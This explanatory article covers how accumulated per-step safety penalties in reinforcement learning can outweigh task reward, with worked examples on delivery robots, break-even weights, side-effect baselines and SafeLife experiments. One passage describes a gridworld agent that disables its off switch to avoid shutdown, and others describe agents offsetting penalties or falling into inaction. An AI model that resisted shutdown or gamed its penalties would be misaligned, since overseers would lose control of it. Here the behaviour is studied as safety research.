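# Balancing accumulated safety penalties against task reward in reinforcement learning

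## Rewards, penalties and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers who want a job done safely usually combine a task reward, which measures progress on the job, with a penalty, which is a negative reward for unsafe, costly or disruptive behaviour.

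Task rewards and safety penalties often arrive on different schedules. An agent may receive the task reward only once, at the end, but incur a penalty at every step, so the penalties may add up to more than the reward. The agent may then learn to stand still, end the attempt early or put off the task. The learning algorithm has worked correctly in such a case, since standing still scores best. Designers can respond by changing the penalty's weight or the formula that combines it with the task reward.

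### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels across a station concourse, for example, might read its sensors once a second and pick a movement. The state is the robot's situation at that moment (where it is, where the people are and how far away the goal is), and the action is the movement it picks. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one trip from the depot, ending at the drop-off point or when a time limit is reached.

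The robot earns a task reward of 10 on arrival and nothing before. For each second within a metre of a person it runs up a cost of 1. Real designs look much like this. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, trained a wheeled robot to cross crowds with a score that adds 1 at the goal and subtracts 0.5 for hitting a person. It also subtracts a small amount for every quarter-second step within 0.2 m of someone, rising to 0.025 at the edge of contact. (Smaller terms reward progress and discourage spinning.)

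The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less: the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for each step of delay. Writing $r_t$ for the task reward and $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, the task return and the total cost of a trip are

$$R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad C=\sum_t \gamma^t c_t .$$

People move unpredictably, so the same policy gives different trips on different days. Comparing policies therefore means comparing the average, or expected, value of each sum, written $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for a policy π. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses similar notation. The value function gives the expected return from each state when following a given policy. With γ = 0.99 and a 40-second route, the value for the task reward is 6.7 at the depot and 9.0 at a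 spot ten seconds short of the drop-off.

Suppose there are four possible policies in the concourse. The straight route reaches the crowd after 5 seconds, the queue route reaches the ticket queue after 10 seconds, and the wall route reaches its only pedestrians after 30 seconds.

| Policy | Trip time | Seconds near people | Task return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the crowd | 20 s | 12 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
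| Along the wall | 40 s | 3 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Past the ticket queue | 40 s | 10 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Stay in the depot | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Total cost comes out a little below the count of seconds because discounting applies to it too.)

### The penalised return and the constrained problem

The usual way to combine the two quantities is to subtract one from the other at every step. The agent receives $r_t-\lambda c_t$, where λ is the penalty weight, and training maximises the penalised return

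$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi).$$

With λ = 0.1, the robot's best policy is to drive straight through the crowd, for a return of 7.1, compared with 6.5 along the wall. With λ = 0.5, the route along the wall is better, with a return of 5.6 compared with 2.8 through the crowd. With λ = 4, every delivery has a negative return, and the best policy is to stay in the depot.

The weight sets how many parcel points offset a second of discomfort, and it has no natural scale. Li, Ju and Shroff point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) that a quantity with much larger values can dominate the sum even when its weight is small. Designers also weight penalties very differently. The robot in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) earns 10 at the goal and loses up to 2.5 for a step within 0.25 m of a person. One step at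 the edge of contact therefore cancels a quarter of the arrival reward, compared with a fortieth for Van Der Meer and colleagues' robot.

An alternative is to keep the cost out of the reward and put a ceiling on it. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is a budget that a person chooses. The technical name for an environment with separate rewards, costs and budgets is a constrained Markov decision process. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard way to state safety requirements during training. They argue that no formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty weight before the training run: too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and under too severe a penalty the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement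 of the same work, uses a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. With a fixed penalty the designer picks the fine and accepts whatever collision rate follows. In the constrained problem the designer picks the collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine. (The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls while it does not.)

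Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that budgets help accountability. A budget has the same units as the cost, so anyone can check whether the trained system meets it, and raising it visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may fit better where the cost is a soft preference. A budget also does not correct a badly chosen cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that an error in it can produce an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward can. They reply that people can learn cost functions from human data as readily as rewards, and that a rule like "do not strike a human" carries over from one job to the next.

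### Achievable pairs and dominance

Each policy has a task return and a total cost, so it can be plotted as a point on a chart. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The wall route dominates the queue route because it has the same task return at about a quarter of the cost. Neither the straight route nor the wall route dominates the other. The points that no other point dominates make up the Pareto front. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) defines the front formally for any number of objectives.

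Staying in the depot is also on the Pareto front, because no other policy in the table has a cost of zero. Discarding dominated policies therefore never removes the do-nothing policy when every useful policy has a positive cost. Excluding it requires a weight, a budget or some other rule for choosing among the undominated policies.

The robot can also randomise, for instance by tossing a coin in the depot to choose between the straight route and the wall. Its expected pair is then halfway between the two points. Li and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment with discounting, the pairs that policies can achieve form a convex polygon (a polytope, with more than two objectives), and that each corner is achieved by a deterministic policy, one that never randomises.

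Maximising the weighted sum for a fixed λ amounts to sliding a straight line of slope λ across the chart until it last touches the polygon, normally at a corner. With a budget of $d=5$, the best policy takes the straight route on about one trip in three and the wall otherwise, for a task return of 7.2. No weight singles this policy out, because it is optimal only at λ ≈ 0.17, where it ties with every other mixture of the two routes, including "always straight", whose accumulated penalty is more than twice the budget. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument with a two-action example in which the one penalty that admits the right policy also makes unsafe and needlessly cautious policies equally optimal.

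If the coin toss is forbidden, the weighted sum can miss even the best single route. Suppose a fifth route takes 35 seconds, with a task return of 7.0 and a cost of 5. No single route dominates it, and it is the best single route within the budget. But it lies just below the line between the wall and the straight route, so it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the value of λ. Ramirez and colleagues describe this more generally. Where the trade-off curve bends inward, a fixed weighted sum reaches only the points on the curve's convex envelope. They expect such curves in deep learning, where the mathematical conditions that rule them out rarely hold.

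### Running penalties and failure penalties

The penalty for being near people is a running penalty. It can apply at every time step, and every route that delivers the parcel incurs some of it. A failure penalty applies when the agent enters a forbidden state, such as knocking someone over, and a safe policy never incurs it. Van Der Meer and colleagues' score includes both kinds, the proximity penalty and a penalty of 0.5 for a collision.

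Increasing the weight on a running penalty lowers the return of every delivery but doesn't change the return of doing nothing. A larger failure penalty lowers the returns only of policies that fail, so a robot that delivers without hitting anybody gets the same return as before and has no new incentive to do nothing.

Massiani and colleagues prove this for a reward $r$ that is replaced with $r-p$ in the failure states, assuming that failure follows within some bounded time once it has become unavoidable. There is then a finite threshold for $p$ above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and does the task as well as any safe policy can. Raising $p$ further does not harm the optimum. They also show that the result does not extend in general to problems with a non-zero budget, for the reason the one-in-three mixture illustrates.

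The kind of penalty depends on the environment as well as the event being penalized. If pedestrians sometimes walk into the robot whatever it does, every policy that makes deliveries will have some collisions, so the collision penalty lowers the return of even good policies, as a running penalty would.

### Reweighting and transforming the objective

Reweighting changes the penalty weight while the objective remains a weighted sum:

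$$J_r-\lambda J_c \;\longrightarrow\; J_r-\lambda' J_c .$$

Lagrange multiplier methods belong here, since at any moment of training the agent still maximises a weighted sum. Transforming the objective replaces the weighted sum with some other function of task reward and cost:

$$J_r-\lambda J_c \;\longrightarrow\; f(J_r,J_c).$$

The function might be a threshold, a product or a curve that makes large losses count for more. A simple version penalizes only the excess over a budget $d$: $f=J_r-\rho\max(0,\,J_c-d)$. With $d=5$, the one-in-three mixture is the robot's best policy for any ρ above about 0.17, whereas a plain weight of 4 was enough to keep the robot in the depot.

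The exact shape of the penalty matters. If the penalty is the square of the excess, the robot always overshoots the limit a little, reaching a cost of 5.09 at ρ = 1, because a very small excess adds almost no penalty. *CSPO* (2026) states the general rule that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as ρ goes to infinity, and that a finite ρ is enough only for certain penalties with a kink, under further conditions. Large coefficients also make training noisier and can lead to overly cautious policies, so the choice of ρ can affect training even when it doesn't change the optimum.

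For long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best policy under a transformation $f$ is undominated if $f$ strictly improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. The excess charge does not meet this condition, because with a budget of 5 it is the same for a cost of 2 as for a cost of 4. Ray and colleagues would consider this an advantage, because they hold that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, past which lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer.

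A drawback of using a nonlinear function is that the best policy may depend on history, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes. Under a weighted sum, the best action depends only on the present state, because past rewards are a fixed amount that no later action can change. But if the penalty for exceeding an allowance applies to each trip separately, a robot that has used up its allowance should behave differently from one that has not, even at the same spot with the same people around it.

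### Where the problem arises

Control engineers have long written objectives of this kind with the sign reversed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the return maximised in reinforcement learning corresponds to the cost minimised in control theory and motion planning. That cost covers the whole objective, including progress on the task. In safe reinforcement learning, which studies learning under safety requirements, "cost" means only the quantity under penalty or budget, and that is the sense used here. Robots that work near people are a standard case in safe reinforcement learning. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to keep its limbs clear of a person. They describe the familiar problem that a small safety weight can permit violations, while a large one can make the policy too conservative. Their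 method takes safety out of the task objective and corrects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

AI safety researchers encountered the same problem when studying side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task does not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room and may knock over a vase. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but may not be able to list every disruption. The paper therefore suggests either penalising change to the environment in general or giving the agent a limited impact budget. The first approach corresponds to the penalised return, and the second to the constrained problem.

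A general penalty makes the weight harder to set, because the task itself changes the environment. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), for example, the penalty should outweigh the few seconds that a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the value of an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a general penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, but replaces the fixed weight λ with one that is calibrated during operation to limit the rate of violations.

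## How per-step penalties add up over an episode

A penalty weight that suits a short task can make a longer one not worth doing, because a longer task accumulates more penalties. The break-even weight is the penalty weight at which doing the task and doing nothing have the same return.

### The break-even weight

Take a task that pays a single reward $R$ at step $T$ and incurs a cost $c$ at each of the $T$ steps before it. (Here $R$ is the payment itself, before discounting.) The costs form a geometric series, so the penalised return of doing the task is

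$$\gamma^T R-\lambda c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})=\gamma^T R-\lambda c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Doing nothing has a return of zero. The two are equal when

$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma^T R\,(1-\gamma)}{c\,(1-\gamma^T)},$$

which becomes $\lambda=R/(cT)$ without discounting. At any higher weight, the best policy is to do nothing. With R = 10 and c = 1, the break-even weights are:

| Steps to the reward | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
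|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0058 | 0.000004 |

Without discounting, making a task four times as long cuts the break-even penalty weight, at which accumulated penalties cancel out the task reward, to a quarter. With γ = 0.99, going from 100 steps to 400 cuts it by a factor of about 32.

Discounting shrinks the reward more than the accumulated penalties, because the penalties start immediately and the reward comes last. Seen from the start of a 100-step task, the reward is worth 3.7 and the penalties, before weighting, add up to 63. For a 400-step task, the reward is worth 0.18, about a twentieth as much, while the penalties add up to 98. Their total can never pass 1/(1−γ) = 100, but the reward loses another 1% of its value with every extra step. For long tasks, the break-even weight therefore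 falls exponentially with task length.

A rough guide is to compare the length of the task with 1/(1−γ), often called the horizon. If the task spans $x=T(1-\gamma)$ horizons, the discounted break-even weight is about $x/(e^x-1)$ times the undiscounted one, which is 58% for a task one horizon long and 7% for a task four horizons long.

Solving the same equation for $T$ gives the longest task worth doing at a given weight:

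$$T_{\max}=\frac{\ln\bigl(1+R(1-\gamma)/(\lambda c)\bigr)}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

With λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 this is 109 steps. If a robot runs errands of mixed length under that weight, its best policy completes the ones up to 109 steps and leaves the rest undone, so a respectable average score could hide the fact that no long errand ever gets finished. Doubling the task reward to 20 extends the limit only to 160 steps. (Without discounting, the limit would double from 200 steps to 400.)

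The formula assumes that there is one way to do the task, that it always succeeds and that doing nothing is free. It's easy to relax each assumption:

- With several routes, each has its own break-even weight, $J_r/J_c$, and the agent should give up only when λ exceeds the highest of them. In the station concourse, the figure is 0.76 for the straight route and 3.0 for the wall route, so the robot should stay in the depot only at weights above 3.0.
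- If attempts succeed with probability $p$ and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the break-even weight shrinks by the factor $p$. An agent that succeeds one time in ten, as a half-trained one might, breaks even on the undiscounted 100-step task at 0.01 instead of 0.1.
- If doing nothing also has a cost, only the difference between the two costs counts. Where idling costs at least as much as working, no weight makes idling the better choice.

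### Step length

$T$ is the number of decisions, and the designer chooses how many the agent makes each second. A robot that needs 100 seconds for a delivery takes 100 steps at one decision per second and 200 steps at two. If the cost stays at 1 per step, doubling the control frequency doubles the undiscounted penalty and halves the break-even weight from 0.1 to 0.05, even though the robot moves as before. The designer can avoid this by stating the cost per second and multiplying it by the step length.

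The discount factor needs a similar correction. At two steps per second, a factor of 0.99 per step compounds to about 0.98 per second. If the designer corrects neither the cost per step nor the discount factor, the break-even weight for the 100-second delivery falls from 0.058 to 0.015. Halving the cost per step and replacing γ with its square root, about 0.995, brings the weight back to 0.058.

Step length matters when designers copy a penalty from one system to another. Van Der Meer and colleagues' robot loses up to 0.025 for each quarter-second step close to a person, or up to 0.1 per second. With the same penalty at 20 steps per second, it would lose up to 0.5 per second, so it would lose as much in one second of almost touching a person as in a collision.

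Only penalties that build up with time should scale with step length. A collision is a single event at any control frequency, so multiplying its penalty by the step length would reduce the penalty for a collision on faster controllers.

### Activity charges, state charges and change charges

So far the penalty has applied at every step of the task, but whether it should depends on what it is for. Suppose the delivery robot has to push a luggage trolley out of a doorway to get through, and the designer wants to discourage it from moving things around. The designer could penalize this in at least three ways.

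An activity penalty applies at every step on which the robot moves, and the break-even formula describes this case directly. The penalty is the same for shoving a trolley as for crossing an empty floor. It also discourages the robot from returning the trolley, since going back takes extra steps.

A state charge applies at every step while the trolley is out of place, whatever the robot is doing in the meantime. If nothing can put the trolley back, a single push sets off an endless series of charges. Counted from the moment of the push, with a per-step charge of λ, they add up to

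$$\lambda\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the total penalty for the push is 100 times the per-step penalty, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 times. A designer who raises γ to make long tasks worthwhile therefore also raises the total penalty for every permanent change, unless they lower the penalty weight to match.

If the episode ends $m$ steps after the push, the multiple is $(1-\gamma^m)/(1-\gamma)$, which is at most $m$. The break-even weight is then the formula from the beginning with $m$ in place of $T$, so it depends on how long the change lasts before the reward arrives, not on the length of the rest of the task. Later changes therefore incur a smaller total penalty. The agent also has an incentive to end the episode once the damage is done, because the penalties stop then even though the trolley is still out of place.

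A change charge applies once, when the trolley moves. How long the trolley then stays out of place makes no difference.

None of these is right for every kind of harm. Standing close to someone for twelve seconds is worse than for three, so a per-second penalty is appropriate. But most of the harm from breaking a vase is done when it breaks, so a penalty at every later step counts the same harm repeatedly.

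### Potential differences

The usual way to build a change charge is to define a potential, a number Φ(s) that measures how far the environment in state $s$ is from where it should be, and to charge for increases in it. Let Φ be 1 while the trolley is out of place and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the cost of a step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state. Added up over an episode, the intermediate values cancel:

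$$\bigl[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\bigl[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\dots+\bigl[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\bigr]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. The total depends only on the first and last states, so a trolley that stays out of place for 400 steps incurs the same total penalty as one that stays out of place for four. If the robot puts the trolley back, the potential falls from 1 to 0 and the penalty for that step is −1, which cancels the original penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, use this method in a gridworld (a simple simulated world of square cells), adding λ to the penalty when a cell departs from its starting value and subtracting λ when the agent resets it.

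With discounting, the sum telescopes if the next state's potential carries an extra factor of γ:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

While the trolley is out of place, each step now has a penalty of γ − 1, which is −0.01 when γ = 0.99. These small negative penalties reduce the total to what a single penalty on the last step would have been.

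If the potential starts at zero and the task reward arrives at step $T$, the penalised return is

$$\gamma^T\bigl[R-\lambda\,\Phi(s_T)\bigr].$$

Reward and penalty now shrink together, so the break-even weight is $R/\Phi(s_T)$ for any task length and discount factor. Without the extra factor of γ, a push at the first step is penalized in full while the reward still shrinks, which leaves long tasks at a disadvantage, though a smaller one. With R = 10, γ = 0.99 and a trolley that never goes back, the break-even weights are as follows.

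| Charging rule | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Activity charge, robot always moving | 0.058 | 0.0018 |
| State charge, trolley moved at the first step | 0.058 | 0.0018 |
| State charge, trolley moved with ten steps to go | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Change charge without the factor γ, trolley moved at the first step | 3.7 | 0.18 |
| Change charge with the factor γ | 10 | 10 |

Safety penalties based on potential differences ignore temporary harm. A robot could block a fire exit for five minutes, clear it before the episode ends and receive no penalty overall. These penalties can also lose their effect. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero for any bounded potential, so the total penalty is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. The same happens if the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. This is useful when potential differences serve as hints to speed up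 learning, because the best policy stays the same, but a penalty meant to change the best policy has to keep the final potential.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, build their impact reward on this principle. They derive it directly from the observed state of the environment, so it works for any task and nobody has to list the possible kinds of damage. They say the potential-based form gives the agent better incentives and simplifies the set of states that the learning algorithm has to consider. The second advantage seems to follow from the telescoping sum. Without discounting, the penalties up to step $t$ add up to Φ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀), so the current state is enough to determine the total penalty so far. This helps because Vamplew and colleagues combine task and impact with non-linear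 rules, under which the best action can otherwise depend on the agent's history.

MO-Gymnasium's *Breakable-Bottles*, a reimplementation of an existing test problem, combines a per-step penalty with a potential-based one. An agent fetches bottles from one end of a short corridor and delivers them to the other, and it may drop one if it carries two at once. It loses 1 every time step, earns a reward for each delivery, and receives a potential-based penalty for bottles left on the ground. Because this last penalty depends on changes in potential, a dropped bottle adds the same total penalty whether it lies there for three steps or thirty. The agent can reverse the penalty by picking the bottle up again, but only in the unbreakable version of the problem.

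In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) study a related family of penalties based on a measure of distance between states. They prove that the penalty's size depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. In their gridworld experiments, the penalties prevented side effects while still letting the agent complete its task.

### Baselines and repeated charging

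Any measure of change, including a potential, needs a state to compare against, called the baseline. The trolley's current position could be compared with where it stood at the start, or with where it would be now if the robot had never moved. The choice of baseline can determine how many times the agent is penalized for one action.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the agent the task reward minus $\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$ at every step, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight and $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state $s'$. One choice of $d$, relative reachability, is based on how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Reachability is 1 for the agent's current state, shrinks by a factor $\gamma_r$ for each step needed to reach another state, and is 0 for a state the agent can never reach. The deviation is the loss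 of reachability compared with the baseline, averaged over all states.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It makes $d$ a state charge and also penalizes the agent for changes that other people or natural processes cause. The paper illustrates this with a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi makes the starting state unreachable, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. With a cruder measure, which checks only whether the starting state is still reachable, the agent left the sushi alone. The starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to prefer one route over another of the same length.

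An inaction baseline avoids the sushi problem by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing all episode. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent gets no penalty. But this baseline can still penalize the agent many times for a single action. In another of the paper's gridworlds, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so rescuing it creates a lasting deviation, and the agent is penalized at every step until the 20-step episode ends. After collecting the reward, the agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which the paper calls offsetting.

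Changing the penalty weight β does not remove the incentive to offset. Once the agent has its reward, only penalties remain in the return, and multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which course of action has the smallest total. The experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* are consistent with this. They tested eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is breaking the vase, the discounted form of relative reachability still scored 0 with the inaction baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

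The version with $\gamma_r=1$ did well with the inaction baseline. In this version, reachability depends only on whether the agent can get to a state at all, so the agent is not penalized for anything it could still reverse. Because the agent could put the vase back on the belt, taking it off incurs no penalty, and there is nothing to offset. However, the penalty no longer discourages reversible disruption.

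The paper's preferred remedy is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. When the agent rescues the vase, it is penalized because the vase is on the floor in the real state but on the belt in the baseline. One step later, the vase is on the floor in both, so there is no further penalty. Every penalty the researchers tested with this baseline performed well on the vase problem.

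This penalty applies when the agent makes a change, but unlike a potential difference, it isn't given back when the agent undoes the change. Whether giving it back is desirable depends on whether the change was part of the task. Doing so encourages the robot to return the trolley, but if Φ measured deviation from the inaction baseline, it would also reward an agent for putting a rescued vase back on the belt. Designers can remove that incentive by taking back the task reward when the agent undoes the task.

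Penalizing an effect only once can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact on the next step, and by the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. The paper solves this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once starting from the current state and once from the baseline, and comparing the two futures. It gives the comparison $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. These weights add up to 1, so a permanent effect that starts immediately counts as one unit instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$ units, and one that starts two steps later counts as $\gamma^2$ units.

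*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shows that a one-off penalty can be much too small when an action's effect is delayed. The penalty measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards, compared with doing nothing for one step. In the paper's example, the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step has a value of 1/(1−γ), and waiting one step before disabling it has a value of γ/(1−γ), so the measured difference is only 1. Compared with being shut down, the difference is 1/(1−γ), or 250 at the paper's default discount factor of γ = 0.996. The version of the agent that makes only the one-step comparison failed this test. Simulating both futures, as in the reachability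 work, restores most of the missing penalty.

Comparing each action with inaction also relies on inaction being harmless. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of a car on a winding road that will crash if its driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash in the inaction baseline would have spilled it anyway.

The stepwise baseline doesn't remove the advantage of doing nothing either, since inaction always has a penalty of zero while any other action may have a positive one. Turner and colleagues found that a low discount factor made the auxiliary values depend heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so a penalty meant to discourage change substantially penalized ordinary movement.

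They also divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to earn the auxiliary rewards, which makes λ comparable across environments. Reaching the goal in their gridworlds gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for that last step is therefore 1, and its net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never ends the episode by reaching the goal.

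## What agents do when penalties dominate

The failure an agent learns depends on what stops the penalties. If standing still incurs no penalty, the agent stands still. If standing still is also penalized, ending the episode may incur the smallest total penalty. If the reward arrives at a fixed time, the agent may do the task but leave it as late as possible.

### Inaction

SafeLife, the gridworld that Wainwright and Eckersley built to test for side effects, follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a marked area, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for leaving through the exit. Fragile green patterns grow among the targets, and the task reward ignores them, so only the penalty of λ per changed cell protects them. (The penalty leaves out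 the goals and the agent's own square.)

Agents were trained with different penalty weights and tested on 100 levels of each type. Static levels change only when the agent disturbs them. Random levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new cells. The table gives the share of the task completed and the damage to green patterns as a share of the maximum.

| Task | Completed, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | Damage, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
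|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, static | 48% | 42% | 26% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| Removing cells, static | 76% | 70% | 49% | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| Creating cells, random | 48% | 29% | 3% | 27% | 23% | 7% |
| Removing cells, random | 76% | 29% | 1% | 28% | 10% | 1% |

Wainwright and Eckersley considered λ = 1 a good trade-off in the static levels, although the agents were still far from safe. They write that agents with larger penalties tended towards inaction and never completed their goals. On average, however, agents at λ = 1.5 still did a quarter of the creation work and half of the removal work. But they seldom left the level, and creation episodes averaged 980 steps out of a limit of about 1,000.

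Agents did much worse on the random levels because the penalty compares each cell with its starting value, so they are also penalized for changes the spawners make. Each new level starts with a burst of penalties, which discourages the agent from leaving the old one, and the randomness of the penalties obscures the task reward. The reluctance to leave is clear in the removal task, where agents at λ = 0.5 still removed 70% of the red cells, but the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988.

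In a third task, the agent only had to reach the exit, which earned one point. A penalty weight of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 7%, and the damage to green patterns didn't fall.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from a company that makes software for tracking experiments, describes finer sweeps of λ in SafeLife. It grades agents by

$$75\,(\text{reward})+25\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right)-200\,(\text{side effects}),$$

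which gives an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps a score of zero. In random creation levels, every trained agent scored below zero, whatever its penalty weight. In random removal levels, the exact weight hardly mattered until λ reached about 0.35. Task performance then dropped quickly, and side effects fell only afterwards, so there was no intermediate weight at which the agent was both useful and safe.

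A sudden drop like this can happen even when training works correctly, because under a weighted sum the best policy can jump from one corner of the achievable set to another when λ changes slightly. Legged robots can be just as sensitive. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) used an AI agent to tune the training of a four-legged robot and found that stability penalties improved the robot's tracking of commands up to a weight of 10 but became destructive at 12.

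A language model has to output something, so the equivalent of inaction is producing text that is unlikely to be penalized. *RLNVR* (2025) combined penalties for echoing the prompt, repetition, lack of diversity, certain patterns and empty responses. The combined penalties outweighed the positive rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, and the model fell back on echoing its prompt and other familiar text, even though echoing was itself penalized. Cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance. The case doesn't give a usable threshold, however, because the paper lists the same maximum total, 0.85, for the original and reduced penalties.

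### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation is the name that Turner and colleagues gave to the auxiliary-reward penalty in *Conservative Agency*. The auxiliary reward functions can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could earn from it by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

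$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the penalty, and the denominator is the scaling term, which cancels out the size of the auxiliary rewards.

In the 2019 gridworlds, the final move to the goal has a net reward of 1 − λ because it leaves every $Q_i(s,a)$ at zero. The reward and this penalty fall on the same step, so discounting shrinks both equally, and doing nothing is better for any λ above 1, however far away the goal is. Penalties on earlier moves can only lower that limit. At the paper's default of λ = 0.67, the final move has a net reward of 0.33 to offset those earlier penalties.

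Inaction is sometimes the right choice. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, and the best outcome is to leave both alone. The one-step version of the agent did so only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. A weight that high would also stop it from finishing any task that ends at a goal.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies the method to SafeLife. The paper uses a single auxiliary reward from a neural network that compresses the agent's view into one number. It also drops the scaling term, so a weight of 1 no longer has the special meaning it had in the gridworlds.

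Turner and colleagues first trained the auxiliary values, then trained the agent for 3.9 million steps while raising the penalty weight λ linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. Starting with a low weight lets the agent learn the task before side effects are heavily penalized. They explain that if λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. In random creation levels, the resulting agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty, with 39% of the side effects. An agent penalized for departing from the starting state usually earned no reward in these levels.

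It's hard to tell how much of this success came from the schedule, because the researchers varied the final weight but always approached it gradually. At a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving. Wainwright and Eckersley had also raised their penalties slowly during training, and their agents still became inactive at λ = 1.5. A gradual increase helps an agent reach a good policy, but it doesn't change whether that policy is worthwhile under the final weight.

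### Ending the episode early

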